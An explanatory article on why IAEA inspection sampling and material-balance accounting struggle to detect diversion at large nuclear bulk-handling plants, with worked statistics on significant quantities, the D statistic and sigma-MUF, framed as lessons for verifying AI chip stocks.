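# Why inspection sampling falls short in large nuclear bulk-handling plants, and what follows for counting AI chips

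## What is inspection sampling meant to guarantee, and why are bulk-handling plants different?

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and record checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep their civil nuclear material out of weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Inspectors cannot measure every fuel rod and drum at all these sites, so they check a random sample large enough that, if a bomb's worth of material were missing, they would probably find evidence of it.

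Inspectors are checking the state itself, rather than guarding material against thieves. The plant's operator weighs the material, keeps the books and lists the inventory, and a government bent on cheating could have any of this falsified. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for explosives "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to find out where missing material went. The IAEA (1985), in a booklet on safeguards at each type of plant, compared the approach to airport security, where staff screen every bag without suspecting any particular passenger. Inspectors look for anomalies, such as a broken seal or a drum that weighs less than the amount on its label, rather than expecting to witness a diversion. Most anomalies turn out to be clerical or measurement mistakes.

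### How much, how soon, how surely

The objective of the standard safeguards agreement is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". "Timely" and "significant" are too vague for planning inspections, so an advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers for them in 1977. According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group offered these numbers as provisional guidelines, and the agency accepted them as such.

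A significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235 in high enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors. These figures allow for what a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and machining, so they are not critical masses. Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, thinks the values for plutonium and high enriched uranium are about eight times too large.

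"Timely" depends on how long a state would need to turn the diverted material into metal bomb components, assuming, pessimistically, that it has already built and tested every other part of the bomb. The IAEA calls this the conversion time. The timeliness goals, which set how often inspectors need to check, follow it loosely. The table combines the glossary's conversion times with the goals that Cochran lists for states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activities.

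| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, as metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Separated plutonium, as oxide or nitrate | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For separated plutonium, the detection time goal is longer than the conversion time, which Cochran finds puzzling. A state that completed the conversion on schedule could have its weapon components ready before the next scheduled check.

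The IAEA still uses the one-month figure. It withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the Israeli and US attacks of June 2025. Its report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency wrote to Tehran on 30 July that its goal for detecting the diversion of one SQ of high enriched uranium was one month, and that verification was therefore overdue. The IAEA (2026) repeated the figure the following February.

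Detection probability is the chance that an inspection raises an alarm if a stated amount, normally one SQ, is missing. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the agency's primary measure of effectiveness for verifying stocks and flows. It depends on how likely inspectors are to pick at least one falsified item and how likely their instrument is to detect the falsification. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training course, gives the usual targets as 90% for plutonium and high enriched uranium, 50% for less dangerous uranium, and 20% where inspectors only need to verify seals on the less dangerous uranium.

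An inspectorate could reach a 100% detection probability by raising the alarm every time, but its alarms would then mean nothing. So planners also set a false-alarm probability, the chance of an alarm when nobody has taken anything. The glossary gives 1% as a typical value. In 1985 the agency planned for less than 5% and relied on follow-up investigation to push the final rate well below that. It treated all of these targets as guidelines, and at difficult plants it was willing to set an inspection goal larger than one SQ. It argued that inspectors would still have some chance, though a lower one, of catching a smaller loss.

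### What can be wrong with an item

A cheating operator who needs 8 kg of plutonium can empty a few containers or take a little from many. The IAEA sorts the resulting defects into three grades. An item has a gross defect if all or most of its declared material is missing, a partial defect if some fraction is missing but a fair amount remains, and a bias defect if only a small fraction is missing.

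Inspectors need a different method for each grade of defect. To find gross defects, they count the items and use a radiation detector to confirm that each one tested contains some nuclear material. To find partial defects, they have to measure how much material an item contains, either by weighing it or by non-destructive assay, which measures the neutrons or gamma rays coming out of a closed container. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International puts the uncertainty of such assays at 1–10%. To find bias defects, inspectors have to send a small sample of the material to a laboratory for destructive analysis, which has an uncertainty of about 0.1–1%. Destructive analysis is slow and expensive, and it works only when inspectors can remove a sample, which rules out finished fuel assemblies.

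Each of these measurements has some error, and its effect on the total depends on whether it is random or systematic. Random error differs from one measurement to the next and averages out. Systematic error stays the same over a whole run of measurements, as with a miscalibrated scale, so repeating the measurement does not reduce it. If an operator weighs 100 drums with a random error of 10 g each, the uncertainty on the total grows only with the square root of the number of drums, to 100 g. If the scale instead reads 10 g too heavy every time, the total is 1 kg too high.

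### The sample-size formula

Suppose a store holds $N$ items and a diverter has to falsify at least $d$ of them to collect one SQ. Inspectors draw $n$ items at random and test each one. Any particular falsified item escapes the draw with probability $1 - n/N$. The diversion goes unnoticed only if all $d$ of them escape, and the chance of that is roughly $(1 - n/N)^d$. Set this equal to $\beta$, the chance of a miss that the inspectors are willing to accept, and solve for $n$:

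$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/d}\right)$$

rounded up to a whole number. This is the formula in the glossary. It is an approximation because the escapes are not quite independent: once one falsified item has escaped, the same $n$ draws fall on the $N-1$ others, and the next falsified item is a little likelier to be among them. The true chance of a miss is therefore slightly lower than $\beta$, and the formula errs on the side of too many checks. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, examined its accuracy as part of the agency's review of its own statistics.

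Geist gives an example in which the formula requires very few checks. A nuclear power plant holds 100 assemblies of low enriched uranium fuel, with an average of 5.2 kg of uranium-235 in each. One SQ is 75 kg, so a diverter would have to replace at least 15 assemblies (75/5.2 = 14.4) with dummies. For a 50% detection probability, $n = 100(1 - 0.5^{1/15}) = 4.5$. Inspectors count all 100 assemblies, pick five at random and check them for radiation. Their exact chance of finding at least one dummy is 56%. By the formula, a 90% chance would take 15 checks, which is still a modest amount of work.

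Sampling saves work when $d$ is large, because a diverter has to take many items and inspectors need to find only one that is missing or fake. If a single item held a whole SQ, $d$ would be 1 and the formula would give $n = 0.9N$ for a 90% chance of detection, so sampling would save little. The same arithmetic applies to any declared stock of discrete items, including AI chips, as long as a check can reliably tell a genuine item from a fake or missing one.

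That proviso is the weak point, because the formula covers only the chance of *selecting* a falsified item. The glossary states the assumption that measurement error is negligible, so that inspectors recognise every falsified item they select. This is close to true for a dummy fuel assembly, but whether inspectors recognise a falsified can of uranium powder depends on how much the diverter took.

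When measurement error is not negligible, inspectors divide the $n$ checks among instruments of different precision. Geist's second example has 200 items of about 5 kg each, again with low enriched uranium and a 50% target. The formula gives 10 checks, which the IAEA's software splits into six for gross defects, three for partial defects and one laboratory analysis for bias defects. One laboratory analysis can be enough because a diverter who spreads a 75 kg theft evenly over all 200 items has to take 375 g, or 7.5% of the contents, from each. Every item is then defective, and a laboratory method accurate to 1% will easily show the shortfall in whichever one the inspectors choose. The portable instrument in the example, accurate to 5%, could well miss it.

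### Sealed items and dissolved fuel

Both examples start from a list of items. The IAEA calls a plant an item facility if all its nuclear material is kept in identifiable units that remain intact while they are there. Most reactors and fuel stores qualify. Inspectors can count the units, read their serial numbers and seal them. If a seal is intact at the next visit, they don't need to measure the contents again. If the records list 100 assemblies and the store holds 99, something is wrong, because measurement uncertainty can't explain the difference.

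Bulk-handling facilities process nuclear material in loose form, as solution, powder or gas. They include enrichment and fuel fabrication plants, but the hardest case is the reprocessing plant, which recovers plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel. The fuel arrives as solid assemblies that can be individually identified. The operator cuts them up and dissolves them in acid. The plutonium then moves in liquid through tanks, pipes and separation columns, mixed with plutonium from other assemblies. It becomes a set of items again only at the end of the process, as cans of oxide powder. In between, there are no individual items whose presence inspectors can check. Inspectors can estimate how much plutonium a tank contains by multiplying the measured volume of liquid by the measured concentration, but each measurement has its own error.

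Some material, called holdup, stays behind in pipes, filters and equipment after shutdown. Operators estimate it mainly from models, and these estimates are less certain than ordinary accounting measurements. Some of it, such as material plated onto the walls of fixed pipes, can be recovered only when operators dismantle the plant.

### The material balance

Since inspectors cannot count a liquid, they fall back on conservation of matter. They draw a boundary around part of the plant and compare what should be inside with what is. Over a set period, often a year, the material balance is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, minus the closing stock. The result is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. Here is an invented plant:

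| | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120.0 |
| Plus receipts | 800.0 |
| Minus shipments | 790.0 |
| Minus closing stock, as measured | 127.5 |

The books say that 130.0 kg should be left. The operator finds 127.5 kg, and MUF is 2.5 kg.

At an item facility, MUF should be zero, and any other value points to a problem. At a bulk-handling facility, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF every time, and it can be negative, which is an apparent gain of plutonium. So the 2.5 kg could be measurement error, poorly estimated holdup, or plutonium diverted for weapons. To judge whether measurement error is a plausible explanation, analysts compare MUF with sigma-MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would produce. A MUF of 2.5 kg calls for an investigation if sigma-MUF is 0.8 kg, because it is more than three standard deviations from zero, but it is unremarkable if sigma-MUF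 is 3 kg.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes a real loss harder to detect. Suppose sigma-MUF is still 3 kg, measurement errors are normally distributed, and the state has taken 8 kg. With the alarm set at 6 kg, inspectors would detect the loss about 75% of the time, and a plant with no missing material would set off the alarm in 2.3% of balances. Raising the threshold to 9 kg cuts false alarms to about 0.1%, but detection drops to 37%. Only better measurement improves both at once, and at a large reprocessing plant sigma-MUF can exceed 8 kg.

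A diverter at such a plant can choose between two methods, a choice the manager of a fuel store does not have. The first is to take material from a container and leave the records unchanged. The IAEA calls this diversion into D, after the statistic for differences between operators' and inspectors' figures. Sampling can catch it because a container then holds less than its label states. The second method, diversion into MUF, is to remove material and adjust the records to show what is really left. Every container then matches its label, so an inspector could measure all of them and find no defect. The loss appears only in the balance, as a larger MUF, and the diverter relies on sigma-MUF being large enough to hide it.

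Sampling can fail at a bulk-handling facility in three ways:

- A diverter can spread the loss over thousands of items, until the shortfall in each is too small for the instruments to recognise.
- The measurement error in the overall balance can be larger than the significant quantity that inspectors are trying to detect.
- The plant may never hold still long enough for inspectors to sample it, a difficulty that near-real-time accountancy tries to get around by closing balances every few days or weeks while the plant runs.

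## What happens when a diversion is spread over thousands of items?

A hypothetical store holds 5,000 cans of plutonium oxide, each of which should contain 2 kg of plutonium, for a total of 10 tonnes. One significant quantity, 8 kg, is 0.08% of that total. A state could divert this amount by emptying four cans, or by taking 1.6 g from every can and leaving the labels unchanged. Inspectors can easily recognise an empty can, but four are hard to find among 5,000. If 1.6 g is missing from every can, every can they pick will be falsified, but they have to detect a shortfall of only 0.08%.

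### Emptying a few cans

Almost any test exposes an empty can. A simple radiation detector will do, and the IAEA (1982), in the statistical volume of its safeguards manual, even accepts tipping a container to check that its weight is about right. The difficulty is getting one of the four empty cans into the sample. By the sample-size formula, inspectors must check about 270 cans for a 20% chance of finding at least one of them, 800 for 50%, 2,190 for 90% (the usual target for plutonium) and 2,640, more than half the store, for 95%.

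These numbers are based on every can holding exactly 2 kg. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) point out in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* that the agency also plans its inspections as if every item held the same amount, the average of the operator's declarations. In real plants the contents vary, and a diverter who wants to falsify as few items as possible will empty the fullest. If three cans held 2.7 kg each, those three would be enough. Inspectors who checked 2,640 cans would then have an 89% chance of detection instead of the 95% they expected. With 800 checks, the chance would be 41% instead of 50%.

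### Taking less from more cans

A diverter who knows that inspectors will only tip the cans has no reason to empty any of them. Suppose tipping exposes a can only if at least half of its contents have gone. The diverter then takes a little under 1 kg from each of about eight cans, and inspectors need a better instrument, which they must use on enough cans to reach one of the eight. The IAEA's manual handles this by adapting the sample-size formula. Let $x$ be the content of an item, $M$ the amount to detect, and $\gamma$ the largest fraction of an item that a diverter can remove without the cruder test exposing it. The diverter must falsify $M/(\gamma x)$ items, so the better instrument has to cover

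$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{\,\gamma x/M}\right)$$

of them, where $\beta$ is again the accepted chance of a miss.

The same reasoning applies to the better instrument. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) give a standard deviation of about 1.1% for a neutron counter measuring a closed can of plutonium oxide. The 1982 manual suggests assuming that an instrument will miss any shortfall smaller than four times its standard deviation, in this case 4.4%, or 88 g. A diverter could therefore collect 8 kg by taking about 88 g from each of 91 cans, and only laboratory analysis would reliably detect the shortfalls.

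| Taken from each can | Cans falsified | Cheapest test that exposes it | Cans to test for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 4 | Tipping, or a simple radiation detector | 2,636 |
| About 1 kg | 8 | Neutron counter | 1,562 |
| 88 g | 91 | Laboratory analysis | 162 |
| 1.6 g | 5,000 | None, on a single can | No number is enough |

So far the tradeoff is fair to the inspectors. As the shortfall in each can shrinks, they need a better and more expensive instrument, but on fewer cans. A diverter also can't get around the plan by mixing methods. Suppose a state takes 4 kg by emptying two cans and another 4 kg in portions of 88 g from other cans. The tipping test has about a 22% chance of missing the empty cans, the laboratory has about the same chance of missing the others, and the chance that both miss is 5%, as planned. The IAEA proves this for any mixture of large and medium defects,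 however they are spread over a plant's different groups of items.

The proof requires the same $\beta$ for every group and every instrument. In the manual's example, a state obtains 60% of the goal amount by falsifying items. If every check meets the 95% standard, inspectors have an 83% chance of catching this. If they relax the standard to 50% for one group, and the state takes the whole amount from that group, the chance falls to 34%.

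### Skimming every can

The operator of a plant that fills 5,000 cans can divert 1.6 g from each by underfilling it, which takes no extra handling. Taking the same amount from each can in a sealed store would be close to impossible, because someone would have to break and replace thousands of seals.

Suppose the inspectors send a sample from one can to a laboratory and compare the result with the operator's figure. The two will differ even if the operator is honest. Suppose the difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 6 g and a systematic error, shared by every can in the inspection, with a standard deviation of 4 g. Both standard deviations include the operator's errors as well as the inspectors'. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{6^2+4^2} = 7.2$ g.

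*The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual rule for single items, which is to raise an alarm if the difference exceeds about three standard deviations. In the store that is 21.6 g. If the diverter took that much from each of 370 cans, half of the falsified cans that inspectors analysed would set off the alarm. The chance drops quickly for smaller amounts, and with 1.6 g missing it is 0.27% per can, compared with 0.13% for an untouched one.

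### Adding up the differences

One can tells the inspectors almost nothing, but a small shortfall that appears in every can should show up in the average. Inspectors therefore calculate the difference statistic, $D$. They subtract their own result from the operator's figure for each can in the sample, average these differences, and multiply by the number of cans in the store:

$$D = \frac{N}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(O_j - I_j)$$

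Here $O_j$ is the operator's figure for can $j$, $I_j$ is the inspectors' figure, $n$ is the number of cans analysed and $N$ is the number in the store. If the store holds 5,000 cans and the operator's figures are 1.6 g too high on average, $D$ is 5,000 × 1.6 g = 8 kg, which is the amount diverted.

The estimate has an error of its own, and averaging shrinks only the random part of it. For errors of a fixed size, Burr and colleagues give the standard deviation of $D$ as

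$$\sigma_D = N\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n}+\sigma_S^2}$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the random error per can and $\sigma_S$ the systematic error. With 6 g and 4 g, and an alarm threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm probability, the store comes out as follows.

| Cans analysed | Random part of the error (kg) | Systematic part (kg) | $\sigma_D$ (kg) | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 20 | 36.1 | 7.7% |
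| 10 | 9.5 | 20 | 22.1 | 10.0% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 20 | 20.2 | 10.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 20 | 20.0 | 10.7% |

The probability of detection levels off at about 11%, only about twice the false-alarm rate. Increasing the number of analyses from ten to 5,000 adds less than one percentage point. This is because underfilling every can by 1.6 g produces exactly the same data as an instrument that is off by 1.6 g, and the inspectors already expect their instruments and the operator's to disagree by around 4 g. With more samples, they can measure the average disagreement more precisely, but they still can't tell what caused it.

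*Verification of Nuclear Material Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu, 1980) reports that when a diverter falsifies every item in a group by the same amount, no other test on the same data has a higher detection probability than $D$ at the same false-alarm rate. Inspectors could instead lower the alarm threshold to 8 kg, which would catch the diversion half the time but also raise a false alarm in about 34% of inspections where nothing is missing.

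Detecting the diversion with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate would require a $\sigma_D$ of about 2.4 kg, so the systematic error would have to be below 0.5 g per can, or 0.024% of the contents.

The same limit appears in a worked example in the IAEA's 1982 manual, for a plant that makes mixed oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium. The goal is to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, but systematic errors contribute 4.9 kg to the standard deviation of $D$. According to the manual, a 95% detection probability is impossible, and even very large samples give only about 50%. The IAEA settled, "somewhat arbitrarily", on 240 analyses.

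In the same manual, a plant making low enriched uranium fuel reaches 95% with 40 analyses, although it handles some 68,000 items. Its systematic errors are much larger in absolute terms, at 296 kg of uranium, but the goal is 1,500 kg, about five times the error. The result depends mainly on the ratio between the amount to detect and the error that the measurements share, and little on the number of items.

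### Are the assumed errors realistic?

The 6 g and 4 g can be checked against the IAEA's target values. A target value is the error that a typical plant laboratory or inspection should be able to achieve under normal conditions. It is not a regulatory requirement, and the best laboratories can do better. The agency has issued lists of these values since 1993, based on a database of paired operator and inspector measurements that now covers more than 30 years.

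To measure the plutonium in a can, someone weighs the can, takes a sample of the powder, and analyzes the sample chemically to determine what fraction is plutonium. The IAEA puts the random and systematic errors of weighing at 0.02% each. Sampling plutonium oxide adds a random error of 0.1%, and the agency has not yet defined a systematic error for it. The error of the chemical analysis depends on the method. The next table combines the errors from all three steps, assuming that the operator and the inspectors use the same method and make independent errors.

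| Method for the plutonium fraction | Random error per can (g) | Systematic error per can (g) | Lowest possible $\sigma_D$ (kg) | Highest chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravimetry (weighing pure oxide) | 3.2 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 28% |
| Isotope dilution mass spectrometry | 5.1 | 2.9 | 14.4 | 14% |
| Titration | 5.1 | 4.3 | 21.4 | 10% |
| Assumed in the example | 6 | 4 | 20 | 11% |

The assumed errors are close to those of titration and somewhat larger than those of mass spectrometry. Gravimetry is more accurate, but it works only on very pure material and still leaves the chance of detection far below 50%. Better chemical analysis could not by itself raise that chance to 95%, because that would allow an error of only 0.5 g per can, and at the target values the systematic errors of the operator's and the inspectors' balances alone add up to almost 0.6 g.

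The table is too pessimistic in treating each systematic error as common to all 5,000 cans, since many such errors last only until the next calibration. If the cans fell into 25 equal batches, and both sides recalibrated independently for each batch, the errors of different batches would partly cancel. The lowest possible $\sigma_D$ in the example would fall from 20 kg to 4 kg, and the ceiling on detection would rise to about 63%. The improvement in practice depends on how much of the error survives recalibration. In the manual's mixed oxide plant, long-term errors, which survive recalibration, made up more than half of the systematic variance.

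Inspectors also have to estimate their own errors from earlier inspections, often from few data. Burr and colleagues simulated a case in which inspectors needed 22 samples to bring $\sigma_D$ down to the level required for 8 kg. When the error estimates came from only four earlier pairs of measurements, the calculated sample size was typically off by 13. Larger studies reduced that to between six and eight.

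### What laboratory analysis costs

*Statistics applied to safeguards* (1993), a Los Alamos course text, explains that inspectors generally don't measure everything because verification is "expensive, time consuming, and disruptive to operations". The target values allow a rough estimate of what analysing every can in the store would involve.

The recommended sample of plutonium oxide is two portions of 1 g. Together they contain about 1.8 g of plutonium, so the inspectors would remove more from each can than the diverter did. Samples from 5,000 cans would contain almost 9 kg of plutonium, more than a significant quantity, and the agency would have to package, ship and account for all of it.

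Analyzing all 5,000 samples would also take a lot of laboratory time. The K-edge densitometer, a relatively quick instrument, measures plutonium in solution by the way it absorbs X-rays. Each sample normally takes three runs of 1,000 to 3,000 seconds. Once technicians had dissolved the powder, a single densitometer running day and night would need six to 17 months for all the samples, and its errors are larger than those of the methods in the table above. Analyzing every sample would raise the detection probability by less than one percentage point compared with analyzing ten. The laboratory would be much better used for the 162 analyses that inspectors need to detect medium defects.

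### Using both kinds of test

The difference statistic $D$ is a poor test for emptied cans. Suppose four cans in the store are empty and inspectors analyse a sample of 100. In 92% of such samples, none of the empty cans appears and $D$ shows no trace of the diversion. Each empty can that does appear adds 100 kg to $D$, because the calculation multiplies its missing 2 kg by 50. The average effect is 8 kg, but no single sample produces that effect.

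Statisticians have to allow for this when they calculate detection probabilities. Franklin (1984), in *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic*, divides the variance of $D$ into a part that comes from which items are sampled and a part that comes from the inspectors' measurement errors. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* adds that falsified data can make the distribution depart markedly from the normal curve, which makes it harder to predict how well a plan will work. Ordinary variation in the items' contents also increases $\sigma_D$ if measurement errors grow in proportion to the amount measured. In an example by Burr and colleagues, items whose contents vary by 50% raise $\sigma_D$ by 15%.

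Tests on single items and the difference statistic, $D$, therefore complement each other, and the 1982 manual already recommended using both. But the agency's current sampling plans assume only item-by-item tests, according to Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) in *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic*. (A stratum is a group of similar items.) They regard $D$ as the better test for bias defects and investigate whether adding it would let inspectors take smaller samples without lowering the detection probability. Krieger and Avenhaus (2019), in *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, had earlier compared plans that use item tests alone, $D$ alone, and both together.

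Burr and colleagues simulated the two tests run separately. In the simulation, a state falsifies some of 200 items and inspectors measure 30.

| Items falsified, out of 200 | Detection by item tests | Detection by $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 17% |
| 30 | 8% | 15% |
| 40 | 6% | 14% |

As expected, the item tests become less likely to detect the falsification as it spreads over more items, and $D$ holds up better. But the comparison makes $D$ look better than it is, because the example sets the alarm for $D$ at one standard deviation, a level that measurement error alone would exceed about 16% of the time. The item tests use a threshold of three standard deviations and would produce a false alarm in at most about 4% of inspections. So $D$ detects almost nothing here. Burr and colleagues call the probabilities low and attribute this mainly to the large measurement errors they assumed, 10%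 random and 5% systematic for each side.

In the 5,000-can store, a combined plan would give 95% detection against a state that emptied cans or took 88 g from each of 91 cans, but only about 11% against a state that underfilled every can. Avenhaus and colleagues argue that planning should use the guaranteed detection probability, which is the probability of detection when the diverter chooses its best strategy. By that standard, adding $D$ helps little, because it raises the chance of detecting skimming only from almost zero to about 11%.

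### Pebble-bed fuel: many items, little to skim

A very large number of items does not by itself cause this problem. Pebble-bed reactors run on graphite balls about the size of billiard balls, each containing thousands of tiny coated uranium particles. China has started up two of these reactors, and US companies are developing others. In one design, each pebble holds about 9 g of uranium enriched to 9.6%, or 0.86 g of uranium-235. A significant quantity of low enriched uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235, so a diverter would need about 87,000 fresh pebbles.

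That makes sampling very efficient. If a store held 400,000 fresh pebbles and a diverter had replaced 87,000 of them with plain graphite balls, inspectors would need to test only 14 for a 95% chance of finding a fake. An operator also cannot easily take a little uranium from every finished pebble, as a powder plant's operator could from every can, because the uranium is sealed inside the coated particles.

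Inspectors cannot look up an individual pebble in the operator's list, as they would a fuel assembly with a serial number. *Conceptual design study of neutron detectors for safeguards measurement of an irradiated pebble* describes hundreds of thousands of identical, unmarked pebbles that circulate continuously through the core. Méndez Torres, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *A Safeguards Perspective on Pebble Bed Modular Reactors (PBMR)*, write of "a sea of unidentifiable pebbles in the core".

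Specialists disagree on whether pebble fuel is item or bulk material. *High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactor with Pebble Fuel*, a proposal for a Chinese plant, treats the fuel as bulk material on receipt, in storage and on shipment, but as items inside the reactor. It bases the accounts on the number of pebbles.

A count of pebbles is useful only if inspectors can also confirm what the pebbles contain, which is harder after irradiation because the uranium content has fallen and plutonium has built up. The neutron detector study therefore designed and simulated three instruments for measuring the fissile material in one pebble at a time. *Burnup Monitoring for Pebble Bed Reactor Systems* (McElroy, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, continues work on the related problem of burnup, the energy a pebble's fuel has already released.

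## Why can measurement error at a large plant exceed the amount inspectors must detect?

If a state diverts plutonium and corrects its records to match, the only trace is a larger MUF. The chance of noticing it depends on sigma-MUF, the measurement error of the balance. At a large plant, most of this error comes from measuring the plutonium that enters and leaves. That error grows roughly in proportion to throughput, while the significant quantity (SQ) stays at 8 kg whether the plant processes 100 kg of plutonium a year or 8,000 kg.

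### Adding up the errors

If the errors in the four amounts in the material balance are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. This is true even for the amounts that the balance subtracts, because uncertainty in shipments makes the result less certain, just as uncertainty in receipts does.

Suppose a plant receives $T$ kg of plutonium in $n$ equal batches. Each measurement has a relative random error $\delta_R$ and a relative systematic error $\delta_S$. Over the whole year, the random errors add up to only $\delta_R T/\sqrt{n}$, but the systematic error comes to $\delta_S T$, however many batches there are. If shipments also come to about $T$ kg in $n$ batches, then

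$$\sigma_{MUF}^2 = T^2\left(\frac{\delta_{R,in}^2+\delta_{R,out}^2}{n}+\delta_{S,in}^2+\delta_{S,out}^2\right)+\sigma_{stock}^2$$

where $\sigma_{stock}$ is the combined error of the opening and closing stocks.

Stock measurements contribute less error than one might expect. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) propagates the errors of a generic plant in much the same way, and in its formula a systematic error in measuring stock applies only to the difference between the opening and closing amounts. An instrument that reads 1% too high overstates both, and the balance subtracts one from the other. Errors in receipts and shipments usually don't cancel like this, because the operator measures the incoming plutonium in dissolved fuel and the outgoing plutonium in a purified product, using different methods with different systematic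 errors.

The next table applies the formula to an invented reprocessing plant at three sizes. The plant handles plutonium in 10 kg batches and closes one balance a year. The random error is 1% per batch, the systematic error is 0.5% for receipts and 0.2% for shipments, and the stocks contribute 1 kg of error. The alarm threshold gives a 5% false-alarm probability.

| Annual throughput (kg) | Random part (kg) | Systematic part (kg) | Sigma-MUF (kg) | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
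|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 41% |
| 8,000 | 4.0 | 43.1 | 43.3 | 7% |

Increasing throughput 80-fold multiplies the random part of sigma-MUF by nine and the systematic part by 80. At the largest size, almost all of sigma-MUF is systematic, so taking more samples from each batch would barely reduce it.

Recalibrating the instruments every month would help more. If the whole systematic error changed independently each time, sigma-MUF would fall to about 13 kg and the chance of detection would rise to 15%. But some systematic error normally survives recalibration. Even if the operator eliminated all of it, random errors and uncertainty in the stocks would still leave a sigma-MUF of 4.1 kg, and inspectors would miss an 8 kg loss more than a third of the time.

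### The 3.29 rule

Inspectors can count on detecting a loss only if it is large enough compared with sigma-MUF. The usual calculation of how large it must be treats MUF as normally distributed, which is reasonable because a balance combines many separate measurements, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution.

If nothing is missing, MUF varies around zero. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so an alarm threshold of $1.645\,\sigma_{MUF}$ gives a false-alarm probability of 5%. If the state has taken an amount $L$, the whole curve shifts and MUF varies around $L$ instead. The chance of an alarm is then

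$$P(\text{alarm}) = 1-\Phi\left(1.645-\frac{L}{\sigma_{MUF}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For this to reach 95%, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations *below* the loss. The loss therefore has to be

$$L = (1.645+1.645)\,\sigma_{MUF} = 3.29\,\sigma_{MUF}$$

A loss of half that size falls exactly on the threshold, and inspectors would detect it half the time.

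To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, sigma-MUF must be no more than 8/3.29 = 2.4 kg. Bonner and colleagues (four of the five worked at the IAEA) write that plants with a large throughput cannot achieve this. In their example, a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium (100 SQs) a year with an error of 0.5% of throughput, so its sigma-MUF is 4 kg. By the formula above, the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss spread over the year is then 64%. The largest commercial plants process about ten times as much.

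Allowing a 5% false-alarm probability makes losses somewhat easier to detect than they would be under the usual alarm threshold. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, puts that threshold at two to three standard deviations. At three, the false-alarm probability falls to about 0.1%, but a loss has to reach 4.6 standard deviations for a 95% chance of detection.

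### Miller's estimate for Rokkasho

In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT applied the rule to Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. He assumed one physical inventory a year and a measurement uncertainty of 1%, the international standard for reprocessing plants at the time. The smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 SQs (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

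Working backwards, 246 kg divided by 3.29 gives a sigma-MUF of about 75 kg, and an uncertainty of 1% then implies an annual throughput of about 7,480 kg. The alarm threshold is 1.645 × 75, or 123 kg. An 8 kg loss moves MUF by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the chance of an alarm is

$$1-\Phi(1.645-0.107) = 6.2\%$$

compared with 5% if the state has taken nothing. An alarm would be almost no evidence of an 8 kg diversion, and the absence of an alarm would be almost no evidence against one.

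Waiting for losses to accumulate doesn't help much either. Suppose the state takes 8 kg a year for ten years, 80 kg in total, and inspectors add up the ten values of MUF. If the errors of different years are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is about 237 kg, and the chance of detection is still below 10%. If the same systematic error persists for all ten years, the chance stays at about 6%.

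Accepting more false alarms would not be a practical solution at Rokkasho. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, argues that the agency should worry less about them. People have put up with more sensitive airport screening since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Lyman thinks civil plutonium deserves similar strictness. This might work for a plant with a sigma-MUF of 4 kg, but at Rokkasho a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would require an alarm threshold of minus 115 kg. Inspectors would have to raise an alarm even when the books showed an apparent gain of 100 kg, and they would raise one in 94% of the years in which nothing was missing.

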